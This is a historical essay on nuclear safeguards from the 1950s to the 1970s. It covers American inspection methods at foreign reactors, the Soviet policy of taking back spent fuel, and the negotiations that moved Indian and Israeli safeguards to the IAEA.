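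All of this depends on the managers being honest, as does the evidence that reassured the AEC about NUMEC. The team noted that the company kept its uranium in locked areas under a custodian, that a guard or receptionist watched the entrance, that visitors signed a register, and that no identifiable container had ever gone missing. These are good reasons to doubt that an employee had walked out with uranium. They would be very weak evidence that a foreign government had not diverted any, because the custodian and the guard would both work for that government. AEC inspectors had also spent months at the plant watching scrap recovery, and inspections like these would be stronger evidence against either theft by an employee or diversion by a government.

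The likely size of a diversion also differs. The AEC staff expected a domestic thief to take only a small amount, so domestic accounting has to be sensitive to small losses. A government could take a whole reactor core or a steady share of a plant's output.

A domestic system also serves an economic purpose, since the owner wants to know how much material he has, where it is and how much he is wasting. Safeguards only have to establish whether any material has left for an unauthorised use. The AEC staff therefore concluded that inspectors could do much less counting where seals or resident inspectors already showed that nothing had left a site.

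## How American inspectors checked foreign reactors, to 1965

AEC inspections abroad usually involved no seals or resident inspectors, so AEC staff had to visit the reactors and count the fuel. In a July 1965 paper on a typical visit, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed, the staff cautioned that past inspections had differed from their description and that later ones might too.

By mid-1965 the United States had agreements with 37 countries. It had exported five operable power reactors, and another 55 American research and test reactors abroad were finished, under construction or planned. AEC inspectors did not have to visit all 60, because some were not yet built, Euratom inspected the plants in its joint programme, and by April 1965 twelve countries had agreed to let the IAEA inspect instead. Most of the reactors left for the AEC to inspect were research reactors.

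Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the subcommittee on the agreements, complained in June 1965 that some developing countries had run these reactors only briefly before shutting them down. An idle reactor is easy to inspect because its fuel stays in place. But barely used fuel is also not very radioactive, so a government could handle it with little shielding. This would have mattered most for fuel that was 90 percent U-235.

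### How often the inspectors went

The AEC planned its inspections half a year at a time. It applied the IAEA's criteria, under which how often it visited a site depended on whether the country had a reprocessing plant, on the type of reactor, and on the kind and amount of nuclear material the reactor used or produced. These criteria included the American formula for reactors, with its 200-gram target and its maximum of six visits a year at 100 megawatts. The AEC had developed the formula with help from the Pacific Northwest Laboratories, a government research centre in Washington State.

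If a 100-megawatt reactor made plutonium at the same rate per megawatt as Yankee, which produced 600 megawatts of heat, it would make roughly 17 kilograms a year, or 2.8 kilograms in the two months between visits. A measurement error of 2 percent would leave an uncertainty of about 56 grams. Inspectors would almost certainly notice a loss of 200 grams, which is more than three times that amount. A government that took slightly less than 200 grams between visits would need nearly seven years to collect a significant quantity.

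The calculation is a little unrealistic because nobody could measure the plutonium until a plant reprocessed the fuel. At the reactor, the inspector counted fuel elements, so the smallest loss he could notice by counting was one element. For a research reactor whose elements each held about 200 grams of U-235, the result was about the same.

Yankee also shows why the rule could not continue unchanged above 100 megawatts. If inspectors visited six times a year, the reactor would make nearly 17 kilograms of plutonium between visits, or about two significant quantities. Keeping that amount to 2.8 kilograms would take 36 visits a year, one every ten days. At that rate, it would be simpler for an inspector to live at the plant.

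Six visits a year is reasonable for used fuel but could easily be too few for unused highly enriched uranium. A rule based on what a reactor could produce would give even fewer visits to the research reactors that ran on this uranium. The AEC's criteria did let it consider the material a reactor used, so it could have visited these reactors more often than their output required.

The IAEA's inspections of American reactors, which began in 1962, give some idea of how the criteria worked in practice. According to a letter from the AEC, the agency had carried out 23 inspections at five reactors by May 1965. Seven of these were at the graphite research reactor at Brookhaven, on Long Island, a little over two a year. These numbers are not entirely firm, since the letter lists three inspections at Yankee, while Gore said in June that IAEA inspectors had been there eight times. He may have been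 counting preparatory visits.

### Three weeks' notice and the fresh fuel

About three weeks before an inspection, the AEC usually asked the American embassy to tell the host government about it and suggest an itinerary. When the inspectors arrived, they met an officer the embassy assigned to the visit, and then usually the national agency responsible for the agreement. They compared the country's records with the AEC's ledger, then planned their work at each site to disturb its operation as little as possible.

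The notice was practical, because somebody had to unlock the storerooms and move the fuel. It also gave a dishonest government three weeks to take undeclared uranium out of a reactor or return diverted fuel, though this was little help if the government had already turned the fuel into metal. By then the IAEA had arrived at Yankee twice without notice, which Seaborg called an important technique for large plants.

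At a reactor, the inspectors usually began with cold storage, where the operator kept unused fuel. They counted the fuel elements and compared the total with the records. If the shipping papers listed serial numbers, the inspectors checked these against the numbers on the elements.

Serial numbers make it harder to show an inspector the same fuel twice. If a country had two reactors that used the same type of fuel element, its officials could move elements from one to the other before the inspector arrived, and a simple count would find nothing missing at either. In July 1964 the AEC sent the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a list of countries with two or more reactors on 90 percent fuel, along with a typical safeguards report sheet. These countries also deserved attention because two full cores could hold 16 kilograms of U-235, nearly two thirds of a significant quantity.

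A serial number does not prove that an element contains uranium, so the inspectors scanned selected elements with a portable gamma-ray spectrometer, which measures the energy and intensity of gamma rays. U-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy as it decays. The inspectors measured the intensity of these gamma rays and compared it with the intensity from a similar element whose U-235 content they knew. An element filled with aluminium would not emit them, and one filled with natural uranium would emit them much more weakly.

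The comparison worked only if the two elements were similar in shape and composition, because uranium absorbs its own gamma rays. A few millimetres of the metal stop nearly all the rays from U-235, so a detector on a thick piece picks up only those from near its surface. The thin plates in many research reactors were much better suited to the method. The AEC's safeguards group had also developed procedures for powders, pellets and the cores of fuel plates. According to the AEC, inspection results agreed with those from calibration at American fuel plants.

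The quality of the check also depended on how many elements the inspectors scanned. If three of the 20 elements in a storeroom are dummies, an inspector who picks five at random has about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one dummy, and picking ten raises the chance to nearly 90 percent. He can worry a government that is thinking of cheating without scanning every element, but he has to choose the elements himself.

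### Used fuel and the running reactor

Used fuel elements sat in hot storage, usually at the bottom of a pool of water that shielded people from the radiation. The inspectors counted them from above and looked for Cerenkov radiation, a blue glow that appears when electrons move through water faster than light does. Gamma rays from used fuel knock such electrons loose, so the glow let inspectors distinguish an element that had been in an operating reactor from a fresh dummy.

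When possible, the inspectors also had an element moved closer to the surface and watched the radiation level there rise, which was a second sign that the element had been in the core. Moving it probably also helped them detect dummies. A dummy lying among real used elements might appear to glow in their radiation, but the inspectors could identify it once it was lifted clear of them.

Both tests could show that an element was radioactive, but not how much U-235 or plutonium it contained. An operator who had removed some of the plates from a used element and put the rest back in the pool might well have passed both. The chemical analysis after the element's return would have exposed the removal months later.

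The fuel in the core of an operating reactor was the hardest to check. In a pool reactor, inspectors could usually look down through the water, count the elements and see them glow. In other reactors they could not see the core. The AEC admitted that its inspectors usually could not directly determine how much nuclear material was in an operating core, which often held most of the fuel. They looked for indirect evidence instead.

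The inspectors first checked the reactor's power. They could compare the reading on the main power meter with a figure calculated from the flow of cooling water and how much the water warmed in the reactor. For example, if 120 kilograms of water flow through a reactor every second and come out 10 degrees Celsius warmer, the reactor is producing about 5 megawatts. An operator who wanted to hide extra running time would have to falsify the readings of the thermometers, flow meter and power meter consistently. The inspectors also read the strip charts, the continuous pen recordings of the reactor's instruments, for periods they selected, and watched the staff calibrate the instruments whenever they could.

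Inspectors also checked the positions of the control rods. These rods absorb neutrons, and the operator moves them in or out to keep the chain reaction steady. The rods have to come out further if someone has removed fuel from the core, or has added natural uranium to make plutonium, because natural uranium also absorbs neutrons. The inspectors could compare the rod positions with those from earlier visits. In special calibrations, staff exchanged fuel elements while the inspectors watched how the rods had to move. Replacing a real element with a dummy would require a large change in rod position.

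Rod positions can change for innocent reasons, however. The fuel burns up, fission products that absorb neutrons accumulate, and researchers insert and remove samples. An inspector who found the rods further out than expected had reason to ask questions, but would need good operating records to interpret the answers.

Finally, the inspectors took portable gamma detectors to the beam ports, the openings through which neutrons reach experiments. They could also find radiation at the cooling pipes, the heat exchangers and the columns that purify the water. These readings mainly confirmed that the reactor had been running at power. Low readings at the pipes would have cast doubt on an operator's claim to have used up fuel in a reactor that had stood idle.

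### Fuel plants, laboratories and the purpose of research

At fuel plants and laboratories the inspectors also had to deal with powder, solutions and loose metal. They counted what they could and weighed the rest. They took samples back to AEC laboratories for analysis and, where possible, watched the plant's own chemists analyse others. The samples they took away were better evidence, because a plant that was helping its government cheat could have rigged its instruments and standards before the visit. But their results would come only after the inspectors had left the country.

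The inspectors used the spectrometer here too, but for some materials, including scrap metal and cylinders of uranium hexafluoride (the compound that enrichment plants process), it could show only that enriched uranium was present. It could also show that a container held plutonium, but the AEC did not claim that it could measure how much. This was a weakness at fuel plants, where scrap and processing losses made a diversion easiest to hide.

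At research reactors and laboratories, inspectors finished by reviewing in detail the experiments that used American material or equipment, to make sure that none served a military purpose. Counting the uranium was not enough, because a government could, for example, use the reactor for research on military reactors without removing any uranium.

Reviewing a reactor's experiments also depended more on the inspector's judgement than any other part of the inspection. Seaborg told the committee that scientists at Nahal Soreq in Israel were producing radioactive isotopes and doing experiments in neutron spectroscopy and low-energy nuclear physics. This is normal work for a university reactor, but data on how neutrons behave can also be useful to a weapons designer, and a physicist planning a bomb would have been unlikely to tell inspectors so. Inspectors could establish that an experiment had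 an obvious civilian purpose, but this did not rule out a military one.

The AEC could also learn what foreign laboratories were doing through visits and partnerships. Its scientists had visited Nahal Soreq. From 1962 Brookhaven National Laboratory advised Turkey's reactor centre on its experiments, and by 1965 Argonne National Laboratory had a similar partnership with South Korea. An AEC official who reviewed the reactor in São Paulo, Brazil, learned that its staff were making their fuel last while they waited for a new core. These contacts were meant to get the reactors used, but a scientist who worked with a laboratory for years probably knew more about its research than an inspector who came for a few days.

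### The visit to Indonesia

Indonesia had a 250-kilowatt TRIGA Mark II reactor and about 3 kilograms of American U-235. An American inspector went there in January 1965, when relations between the two governments were very bad. Myron Kratzer, who ran the AEC's international division, told the committee in April that the result was "completely satisfactory". Indonesian officials had received the inspector well, and he had accounted for all the material.

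The inspection tested Indonesia's willingness to admit an American inspector more than the AEC's methods. TRIGA reactors normally ran on fuel enriched to about 20 percent, and 3 kilograms of U-235 in that form is 4 percent of a significant quantity, or 12 percent if the fuel counts as highly enriched. The AEC's 1954 figures for 20 percent fuel suggest that such a small reactor would make less than 2 grams of plutonium a year, even running continuously. A government had little reason to divert such small amounts or to refuse the visit.

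The Indonesian case is still good evidence that inspection could continue during a political quarrel. Seaborg said that Indonesia was complying fully with its agreement. The inspector's work was technical, the officials who received him ran a reactor that depended on American fuel, and neither side had anything to gain by involving them in the dispute.

But Gore had read a forecast that the two countries would break off relations, and he asked what would happen to the agreement if they did. Seaborg could say only that "the highest councils in Government" were studying the question. A break would have been awkward for the AEC, which relied on the embassy to announce inspections and look after its inspectors. Kratzer's report also described only what had been there in January. The fuel could have been moved before the April hearing, although nobody suggested that it had.

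### What the AEC could not yet do

An inspector who came a few times a year had little chance of catching an operator who irradiated undeclared uranium between visits. The operator could load the uranium after one inspection and remove it during the three weeks' notice before the next. If he also kept false records, the inspector would find the declared fuel and the rods in their proper places. Resident inspectors would have closed this gap at large power reactors, where it mattered most.

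Trustworthy instruments could have reduced the need for inspectors. The AEC was trying to develop instruments that an operator could not alter without leaving a trace, but admitted that its work so far showed this was not easy. Even a power meter of this kind would have given only a rough estimate of plutonium production.

The AEC staff saw more promise in devices that simply showed whether something had happened, such as the opening of a reactor. The IAEA had already put seals on Yankee. Operators of a reactor like this have to shut it down and remove the cover of its pressure vessel to reach the fuel, so an unbroken seal on the cover is good evidence that no fuel element has gone in or out since the last visit. The seal does more than a power meter could, and an inspector can check it in minutes. A seal on the cover does not work for reactors that change their fuel while they run, and it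 does not cover used fuel already in the storage pool.

The staff were still fairly confident, writing that all the evidence so far indicated that safeguards would be effective without unduly disturbing a plant or noticeably raising the price of its electricity. But that evidence came mostly from research reactors, which had been easy to inspect and where diversion would have gained a government little. Henry Smyth, the American representative at the IAEA, told the committee that "the real test of the whole system" would come in the next four or five years, with the big power plants. Kratzer said that AEC staff accompanied IAEA inspectors at American reactors partly to get ideas on how to do the work.

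AEC staff also wrote that the number of inspectors would have to grow "many fold" as nuclear power spread, and that the system had to be extended to large fabrication and reprocessing plants. One inspector had been enough for Indonesia, but Downing describes a ten-man team at the West Valley reprocessing plant in 1967. The IAEA's entire inspectorate had fourteen members in July 1965, including a lawyer.

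## Soviet supply and the return of spent fuel

The Soviet Union also sold reactors, but it managed with fewer inspectors than the AEC's staff foresaw by having most buyers of its power reactors return the used fuel, which contained the plutonium. It had been less cautious with its first exports, in 1955, which came with no known duty to return fuel and, as far as the published terms show, no inspectors.

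### The research reactors of 1955

On 18 January 1955 the Soviet government offered to help China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and East Germany set up nuclear research, and in April it added Hungary and Bulgaria. By the end of May it had signed agreements with all the main countries of its bloc, according to *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Jonas 1958), a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force. It promised each country a research reactor and a particle accelerator, specialists to assemble them, radioactive isotopes until the reactor could make its own, training in Soviet institutes, and free technical documents.

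The recipients had to pay what the machines cost to make, although several had been sending uranium ore to the Soviet Union since the war, some of it as reparations. Poland was still arguing about the price in December 1956, and its reactor eventually cost about a million dollars. The United States was more generous, granting up to $350,000, about half the cost of a research project.

The East European reactors used ordinary water and produced about 2 megawatts of heat. The CIA's *Nuclear Programs of Eastern Europe* (1979) lists Bulgaria's, which started up in 1961, as running on uranium enriched to 10 percent, half the American limit of 1955. These reactors also made very little plutonium. At the rate the AEC estimated for 20 percent fuel, a 2-megawatt reactor would make about 15 grams a year, and 10 percent fuel might double that.

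China chose a larger reactor that used heavy water and uranium enriched to only 2 percent, so nearly all its uranium was U-238. Its operators could raise its power from 6.5 megawatts to 10. Even at a generous one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would have needed more than three years at 6.5 megawatts to make a significant quantity. Outside the bloc, Egypt received a substantial share of Soviet atomic aid, including a 2-megawatt reactor that started up in 1961. India and the Soviet Union negotiated in 1955 but could not agree on terms.

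Jonas's list of terms includes no Soviet right to inspect, but it comes from public announcements, and the agreements may have contained unpublished clauses. Still, Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, also found Soviet policy lax on safeguards in the mid-1950s. As one sign, he cites accounting inside the Soviet Union so loose that a plant manager could have diverted material without Moscow knowing. Gloria Duffy thought that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had accepted the risk in return for political benefits.

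Moscow could also learn a lot without inspectors. Soviet specialists assembled the reactors, and many of the people who ran them had trained in Soviet institutes. In 1956 the Soviet Union set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. The other members paid slightly more than half its running costs, yet all five of its laboratories had Soviet directors. Jonas saw the institute as a way to keep advanced research where Moscow could watch it.

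This kind of supervision depended on the recipient's goodwill. After the Hungarian uprising of 1956, some bloc governments made Moscow withdraw some of its technical advisers, but Moscow regained part of its access through exchange agreements between academies of science.

### China after the specialists left

Soviet specialists were helping China build an enrichment plant under secret agreements that went well beyond research, although Jonas expected the Soviet Union to insist on controlling any important nuclear plant it allowed China to have. The Soviet Union withdrew the specialists in 1960. China finished the plant without them and in October 1964 tested a bomb made from highly enriched uranium.

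A rule on returning fuel would not have prevented this, because the bomb material did not come from the small research reactor. The Soviet mistake was to export an enrichment plant, since nobody can take back such a plant or the knowledge of how to run it.

Potter dates the strict Soviet export policy to 1958, before the final break with China. Soviet leaders grew more worried that summer, when China and the United States came close to war over the Taiwan Strait and Mao seemed indifferent to nuclear escalation. Afterwards the Soviet Union sold its allies reactors but not the plants that could turn reactor fuel into bomb material.

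### Taking back the plutonium

The return rule is hard to date exactly. In 1958 East Germany already had to send its used fuel to the Soviet Union for reprocessing because it had no plant of its own, and Jonas predicted that Moscow would try to keep it that way. *Difficult Legacy* (Cochran, Bowling and Powers, 1996), a Natural Resources Defense Council report, traces an early formal commitment by Hungary to a 1966 nuclear cooperation agreement. Hungary did not start its first power reactor until December 1982.

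By 1979 the CIA expected all spent fuel from East European reactors to go to the Soviet Union, with two exceptions. Yugoslavia would store the spent fuel from its American-built reactor on site, and Romania would keep the spent fuel from the reactors it was buying from Canada. The return rule therefore seems to have been tied to Soviet reactors, even though the Soviet Union also sold enrichment to Western Europe and was, according to RAND's *Soviet nuclear energy*, the region's largest supplier of it.

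The standard Soviet export reactor, the VVER-440, generated 440 megawatts of electricity and discharged about 12.3 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Each tonne contained about 9 kilograms of plutonium, so a single reactor produced roughly 110 kilograms a year, or nearly fourteen significant quantities.

Spent fuel usually cooled for about two years in a pool at the power station. Trains then took it to the Mayak complex in the Urals, where a plant separated the plutonium and uranium. Bulgaria paid nothing for this until its agreement expired in 1990. Finland, which was outside the Soviet bloc, renegotiated its contract every five years.

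Removing the spent fuel reduced the need for inspection. A government cannot divert plutonium that has left the country, or build up a stock over decades and then expel the inspectors. It also has no peaceful reason to build a reprocessing plant when it has no fuel to put in one, so building one would be a warning. The shipments also let the supplier check for diversion. A VVER-440 core holds about 42 tonnes of uranium in roughly 350 assemblies, so each used assembly contains about a kilogram of plutonium. Anyone diverting a significant quantity would have to remove about eight assemblies, and the supplier could find them missing by counting.

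Spent fuel stayed in the pool for two years before its return, far longer than the one to three months the IAEA estimates it takes to turn spent fuel into bomb parts. Plutonium from missing assemblies could therefore be in a weapon long before the return shipment arrived. Counting the returned assemblies would also miss undeclared uranium, as would the American analysis of returned fuel. Removal limited how much plutonium a country could collect, but it did not give early warning. For that, the Soviet Union relied on the IAEA, whose inspectors covered its East European allies under the NPT from the 1970s.

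### Finland and some exceptions

The rule worked in Finland, where the Soviet Union had supplied the two reactors at Loviisa, which started up in 1977 and 1980. Finnish law in the 1970s required nuclear waste to leave the country, so both governments wanted the spent fuel returned. Finland sent back 280 tonnes in thirteen shipments between 1981 and 1994. At 9 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, this fuel contained about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium, or more than 300 significant quantities. The agreement did not require the Soviet Union to return any of it.

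Even so, the Loviisa pools held about 141 tonnes of spent fuel in late 1994. This was nearly five years' output and contained more than a tonne of plutonium. A country that kept its side of the arrangement could still hold enough spent fuel for over a hundred bombs, and only inspection could safeguard it.

The rule did not apply everywhere. The Soviet Union did not reprocess fuel from the RBMK, a different reactor type that it built only on its own territory. Two RBMKs were in Lithuania, and although Lithuania had a take-back agreement, none of the reactors' fuel went to Russia. When Lithuania became independent, it inherited the fuel and the reactors, which could produce about 525 kilograms of plutonium a year.

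Soviet officials told the Americans that returning spent fuel was their general policy, but in the early 1980s they would not confirm that it applied to the power station they were building in Cuba. One option was to leave the fuel in Cuba for longer than the usual two years. In 1980 Cuba accepted IAEA safeguards on the plant, which never went into operation.

The Soviet Union also needed recipients to keep choosing reactors that ran on enriched uranium, which no other country in its bloc could make. Czechoslovakia had its own uranium mines and in 1958 began building a reactor, the A-1, that ran on natural uranium and heavy water. The project suffered fourteen years of delays. The CIA blamed them on inadequate Soviet help, which it thought was meant to impede an independent Czechoslovak design. The A-1 started in 1973 and had several accidents. By 1979 Czechoslovakia was basing its programme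 on Soviet-designed reactors. The CIA was guessing about Soviet motives, and the accidents suggest that the design also had problems.

The rule also could not control exports of heavy water, because heavy water can be used to make plutonium in fuel from another supplier. In September 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India 200 tons in instalments, and it shipped 55 that year. According to an account that Potter cites, the contract for the next 75 tons followed in December 1977, a month after India had accepted IAEA safeguards. The safeguards would begin only when some of the Soviet water entered the Rajasthan power station. India may have bought the water as insurance and hoped never to use it there, in which case the safeguards would not have started.

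### The supplier's obligation after 1991

A supplier that takes back spent fuel has to accept the waste as well as the plutonium, and reprocess or store both for as long as its customers run their reactors. The Soviet arrangement was under strain by September 1983, when the trade weekly Nucleonics Week reported that East European countries were adding storage because Soviet reprocessing had slowed.

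In December 1991 Russia passed an environmental law that banned bringing in radioactive waste for storage or disposal. The Ministry of Atomic Energy argued that spent fuel was not waste, and in 1995 the government issued three decrees to allow imports for reprocessing. The last required the waste from reprocessing to go back to the country that had sent the fuel. Members of the Russian parliament challenged the first decree in the Constitutional Court, which refused to hear the case. According to Chuen's *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel*, commercial imports remained illegal until July 2001. Three pieces of legislation removed the ban, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

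The former allies had to pay Russia to take their spent fuel or keep it. Hungary sent about 110 tonnes to Mayak in January 1995, and Russia received $10 million for each shipment. Bulgaria stored its fuel in pools at the Kozloduy power station, where its reactors produced about 486 kilograms of plutonium in 1994. The Czech Republic decided in 1992 that reprocessing was uneconomic and planned its own dry storage. By 1994 Finland had banned the export of nuclear waste, with a temporary exception for Loviisa. The plutonium was no safer in 1995 than in 1985, but much more of it was staying in countries where only IAEA inspectors could verify its presence.

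### Soviet removal and American inspection

The United States had required the return of its leased research reactor fuel since 1955, but it let power reactor fuel stay abroad. Decades later, US policy still opposed taking back power reactor fuel, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Soviet Union did the reverse, collecting power reactor fuel but normally leaving research reactor fuel where it was. The National Academies put the enrichment of that fuel at 36 to 90 percent, much higher than Bulgaria's 10 percent. The Soviet government decided in the early 1970s to convert the research reactors to less enriched fuel, but the work stopped when the country broke up.

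| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting missing power reactor fuel | Its own inspectors, then the IAEA | A count when the fuel left, after about two years; IAEA inspectors from the 1970s |
| Detecting undeclared uranium in a reactor | Operating records and inspection, with large gaps | IAEA inspection only |
| Plutonium in used power reactor fuel | Could stay in the recipient country | Left, once the fuel had cooled |
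| Highly enriched research reactor fuel | Returned after use | Mostly stayed |
| Main means of enforcement | Stopping supply, demanding return | Stopping supply, political control of allies |

The Soviet omission was expensive to repair. Russia, the United States and the IAEA began talks in 1999 and found more than 20 research reactors in 17 countries with Soviet or Russian fuel, according to the IAEA's *Experience of Shipping Russian-Origin Research Reactor Spent Fuel to the Russian Federation* (2009). The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2005) reported a US Department of Energy estimate that returning the fuel could cost about $100 million. At that point, only unused fuel had been shipped back. According to Bellona (2006), Russia had received 228 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from nine countries, including Libya, by August 2006. Depending on its enrichment, this was between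 three and eight significant quantities.

For power reactors, the Soviet practice of taking back spent fuel was a stronger safeguard than American inspection. An American inspector could establish only where the plutonium was on the day of his visit, but once spent fuel had left the country, the Soviet Union no longer had to trust the recipient's intentions for it. The Soviet Union could also enforce its terms more easily. Its East European customers had no other source of enriched uranium within the bloc, and a country that refused to return fuel would have been defying the government whose army dominated the region. Finland was not in that position but still returned its fuel, probably because it wanted to be rid of the waste.

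The United States could not easily have copied the Soviet arrangement in the 1950s. Japan and the Euratom countries wanted to eventually reprocess their own fuel and use the plutonium in new reactors, so they would have found it harder to give up their spent fuel than to accept inspectors. The United States would also have had to take spent fuel from every reactor it had sold.

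## Objections to inspectors and the transfer to the IAEA, 1957 to 1970

Recipients accepted inspectors more readily than the loss of their spent fuel, but inspectors were still unwelcome in many countries. The Soviet Union appealed to this dislike. According to Willrich's *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, it made a point of not asking for explicit safeguards in its agreements, ostensibly out of respect for the recipient's sovereignty. The United States did ask for them, so it had to answer the objections. From 1963 it was also asking recipients to let IAEA inspectors replace its own.

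### The objections and the American replies

India objected early to inspections, on grounds of sovereignty and status. Senator John Pastore had presented the plan for the IAEA at the United Nations in 1955 as a member of the American delegation. He recalled at a 1963 hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the Indians considered themselves as worthy as anybody else and did not see why they should be inspected when other countries were not. Others objected in Vienna. Fischer recalls that several members of the IAEA's board vigorously opposed the Agency's first safeguards agreement, in January 1959, although it covered only a small Japanese reactor and its fuel. The Soviet Union compared the Agency's safeguards to a "spider's web" that would ensnare developing countries and stifle their science.

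Henry Smyth, the American representative at the IAEA, gave the usual American reply in 1962, at the hearing published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962). He said that a prudent manager of a nuclear power plant would occasionally ask outsiders to look over his records, so the only real objection to international inspection was "a psychological and political one". This was a fair answer to complaints about the burden of inspection. It did not answer India's complaint that other governments would decide which countries to inspect, because a manager chooses his auditors and can dismiss them. To show that inspection did not intrude on sovereignty, the United States put four of its own civilian reactors under IAEA inspection, but by April 1965 no other country had done the same.

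India also had a more specific objection, to safeguards on equipment. If it bought a reactor from the United States, it had to accept inspectors, while a richer country could build the same reactor at home, fuel it with its own uranium and admit nobody. Smyth told the committee in 1963 that India thought this unfair to developing countries, which would have difficulty making their own equipment. The inequality was real, and plutonium from a home-built reactor is no less dangerous. But the United States could not remove the inequality on its own, because its only claim to inspect a country came from having supplied it. The NPT later extended safeguards to home-built reactors in member states without nuclear weapons, but exempted the nuclear powers.

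American officials had more trouble defending their own exemption. Representative Craig Hosmer of California pointed out in 1962 that IAEA inspectors might try to follow spent fuel returned to the United States into reprocessing plants that also handled military material. He asked whether a country that led the peaceful programme should not be free from suspicion. Smyth called this perfectly logical but doubted that the matter would be decided on logic. He hoped the United States would eventually have separate civilian plants that it could open to inspection.

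Many IAEA members also feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Charles Thomas, a State Department official, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April 1965 that the Agency had adopted a confidentiality rule in response. It could give specific information from inspections only to its Board of Governors and to staff who needed it for their work. It could publish a summary list of safeguarded items, but it needed the agreement of the board and all the states directly concerned to publish more. An inspector who leaked information could lose his job.

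The rule also kept information from the United States. Representative Melvin Price asked whether Washington would get a complete report on IAEA inspections in Israel, and Thomas answered that this was not the intention. The United States would learn of a violation through its permanent seat on the board. But the AEC had received its own inspectors' findings in full, so the transfer reduced what it knew about routine inspections.

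According to an Israeli press report that Price cited, Israel feared that unfriendly members of the IAEA would try to embarrass it by proposing a series of inspectors whom it would have to refuse. The IAEA's rules allowed a country to formally object to an inspector, but each refusal could look like an attempt to hide something. Smyth replied that the IAEA consulted governments informally before it assigned anyone, and the revised rules of 1965 made this consultation explicit.

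He also listed the inspectors' nationalities. They came from eleven countries, including the Soviet Union, Hungary and Pakistan, but none came from an Arab country. Pakistan had fought India over Kashmir and did not recognise Israel, so India and Israel would probably each have refused at least one inspector.

### Tarapur, 1961 to 1963

In May 1962 an advisory committee that Smyth chaired recommended moving the activities under American bilateral agreements to the IAEA "wherever practical". By August the State Department and the AEC were discussing a new bilateral agreement with India. Representative Chet Holifield, who then chaired the Joint Committee, remarked that this seemed directly contrary to Smyth's advice.

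The agreement was for a 380-megawatt power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India had first planned to fuel the station with natural uranium, so that it would not depend on American enrichment. Thomas told the committee that an American company, probably Westinghouse, had asked India to let firms with enriched-uranium reactors bid too. Two American companies then made the lowest bids, and General Electric was to build two boiling-water reactors. An American loan of up to $80 million would cover the foreign-exchange costs. If each reactor made plutonium at the same rate as the similarly sized Yankee reactor, the station would produce about 200 kilograms a year, or 25 significant quantities.

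India had always accepted in principle that enriched fuel should come with safeguards, and it was willing to let American inspectors apply them, but it was much less willing to commit to IAEA inspectors. In early 1963 the negotiators were considering a clause that promised only "sympathetic consideration" of IAEA safeguards.

Pastore, who had succeeded Holifield as chairman, objected in a letter to Seaborg on 19 February. He called such wording "pussyfooting" and wanted the agreement to require India to admit the IAEA once the Agency had a suitable system. Four weeks earlier, the State Department had told the committee that it would make a determined effort to move safeguards to the IAEA. Pastore could not see how other countries would accept this policy if the United States abandoned it in its first important test. He thought the United States should set a precedent while India was asking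 for finance. He also doubted that India was ready to build and run such a large reactor.

Seaborg replied on 1 March that the AEC was pressing India on the principle. He defended India's engineers, who had designed and built a small research reactor themselves and had run it since 1956. Talks resumed in Washington three days later with Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme.

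The Joint Committee had no veto, but its chairman had told the AEC that the proposed clause was not good enough. AEC Commissioner James Ramey later said that "a little help from the Joint Committee" had contributed to persuading India.

Changes at the IAEA probably helped as well. The Agency's rules covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of heat, so it could not have inspected Tarapur. On 19 June its board provisionally approved rules for larger ones. Fischer says that the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to fully support IAEA safeguards that year, mainly because it was worried about West Germany's nuclear programme. India therefore lost its most powerful ally in opposing them.

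The two governments announced on 29 June that they had nearly finished the text, and they signed it in August. India agreed in principle to request a trilateral agreement once the IAEA had adopted rules for large reactors that were generally consistent with the American safeguards. Under a trilateral agreement, the United States and a recipient hand the administration of their bilateral safeguards to the IAEA. India's commitment was a real obligation, which a promise of sympathetic consideration would not have been.

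India obtained several conditions in return. It could delay the transfer until Tarapur was running reliably at full power, and American inspectors would inspect the plant until then. If the talks on a trilateral agreement failed, either side could end the bilateral agreement, but the United States could do so only if its other partners had by then widely accepted IAEA safeguards, because India did not want to be the only country under them. The American negotiators made clear that Euratom's members, which inspected themselves, did not count. Smyth admitted that this had been "a difficult point". The United States also agreed in principle to let the IAEA follow plutonium from Tarapur if it came back to America, the situation Hosmer had worried about.

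Neither government gave up its principle on whether safeguards should apply to equipment. The agreement noted India's objection but still applied safeguards to the American equipment at Tarapur. India could accept this because it had promised to run the station only on American enriched uranium or on plutonium made from it, so safeguards on the fuel would cover the reactors anyway. In exchange, the United States agreed to sell India up to 14,500 kilograms of U-235 over 25 years, or nearly 200 significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. India's case for admitting inspectors therefore depended on the fuel supply, over which the two governments later quarrelled.

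By the September 1963 hearing, Pastore had accepted the terms and was asking about the quality of General Electric's work. He said he had been firm earlier because the United States was demanding international inspection of Soviet territory in the disarmament talks. If it gave way on inspecting peaceful reactors, he said, it would be in a poor position to insist on inspecting weapons.

India had accepted the transfer of safeguards to the IAEA in principle but had not conceded on its timing. The agreement between the IAEA, India and the United States came into force on 27 January 1971, more than seven years after the bilateral agreement.

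### The Israeli renewal, 1964 and 1965

Israel's 1955 agreement originally ran for five years, and the United States then renewed it only for short periods to press Israel to accept IAEA safeguards. In April 1965 Price asked why the latest proposal was for ten years when earlier extensions had been for two or three. Seaborg answered that the AEC had agreed only to short periods while it was trying to persuade Israel, and other countries in the same position, to let the IAEA take over safeguards. Once Israel accepted, there was no reason to keep the term short.

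Granting short extensions worked because Israel's reactor at Nahal Soreq ran on American fuel. Each time the agreement neared expiry, Israel had to ask for more time, and the AEC could raise the transfer to the IAEA again. In the summer of 1964 the two governments agreed to extend the agreement by only nine months. Israel intended to let it lapse in April 1965 and then buy its uranium through the IAEA, which would take over the safeguards on what the United States had already supplied.

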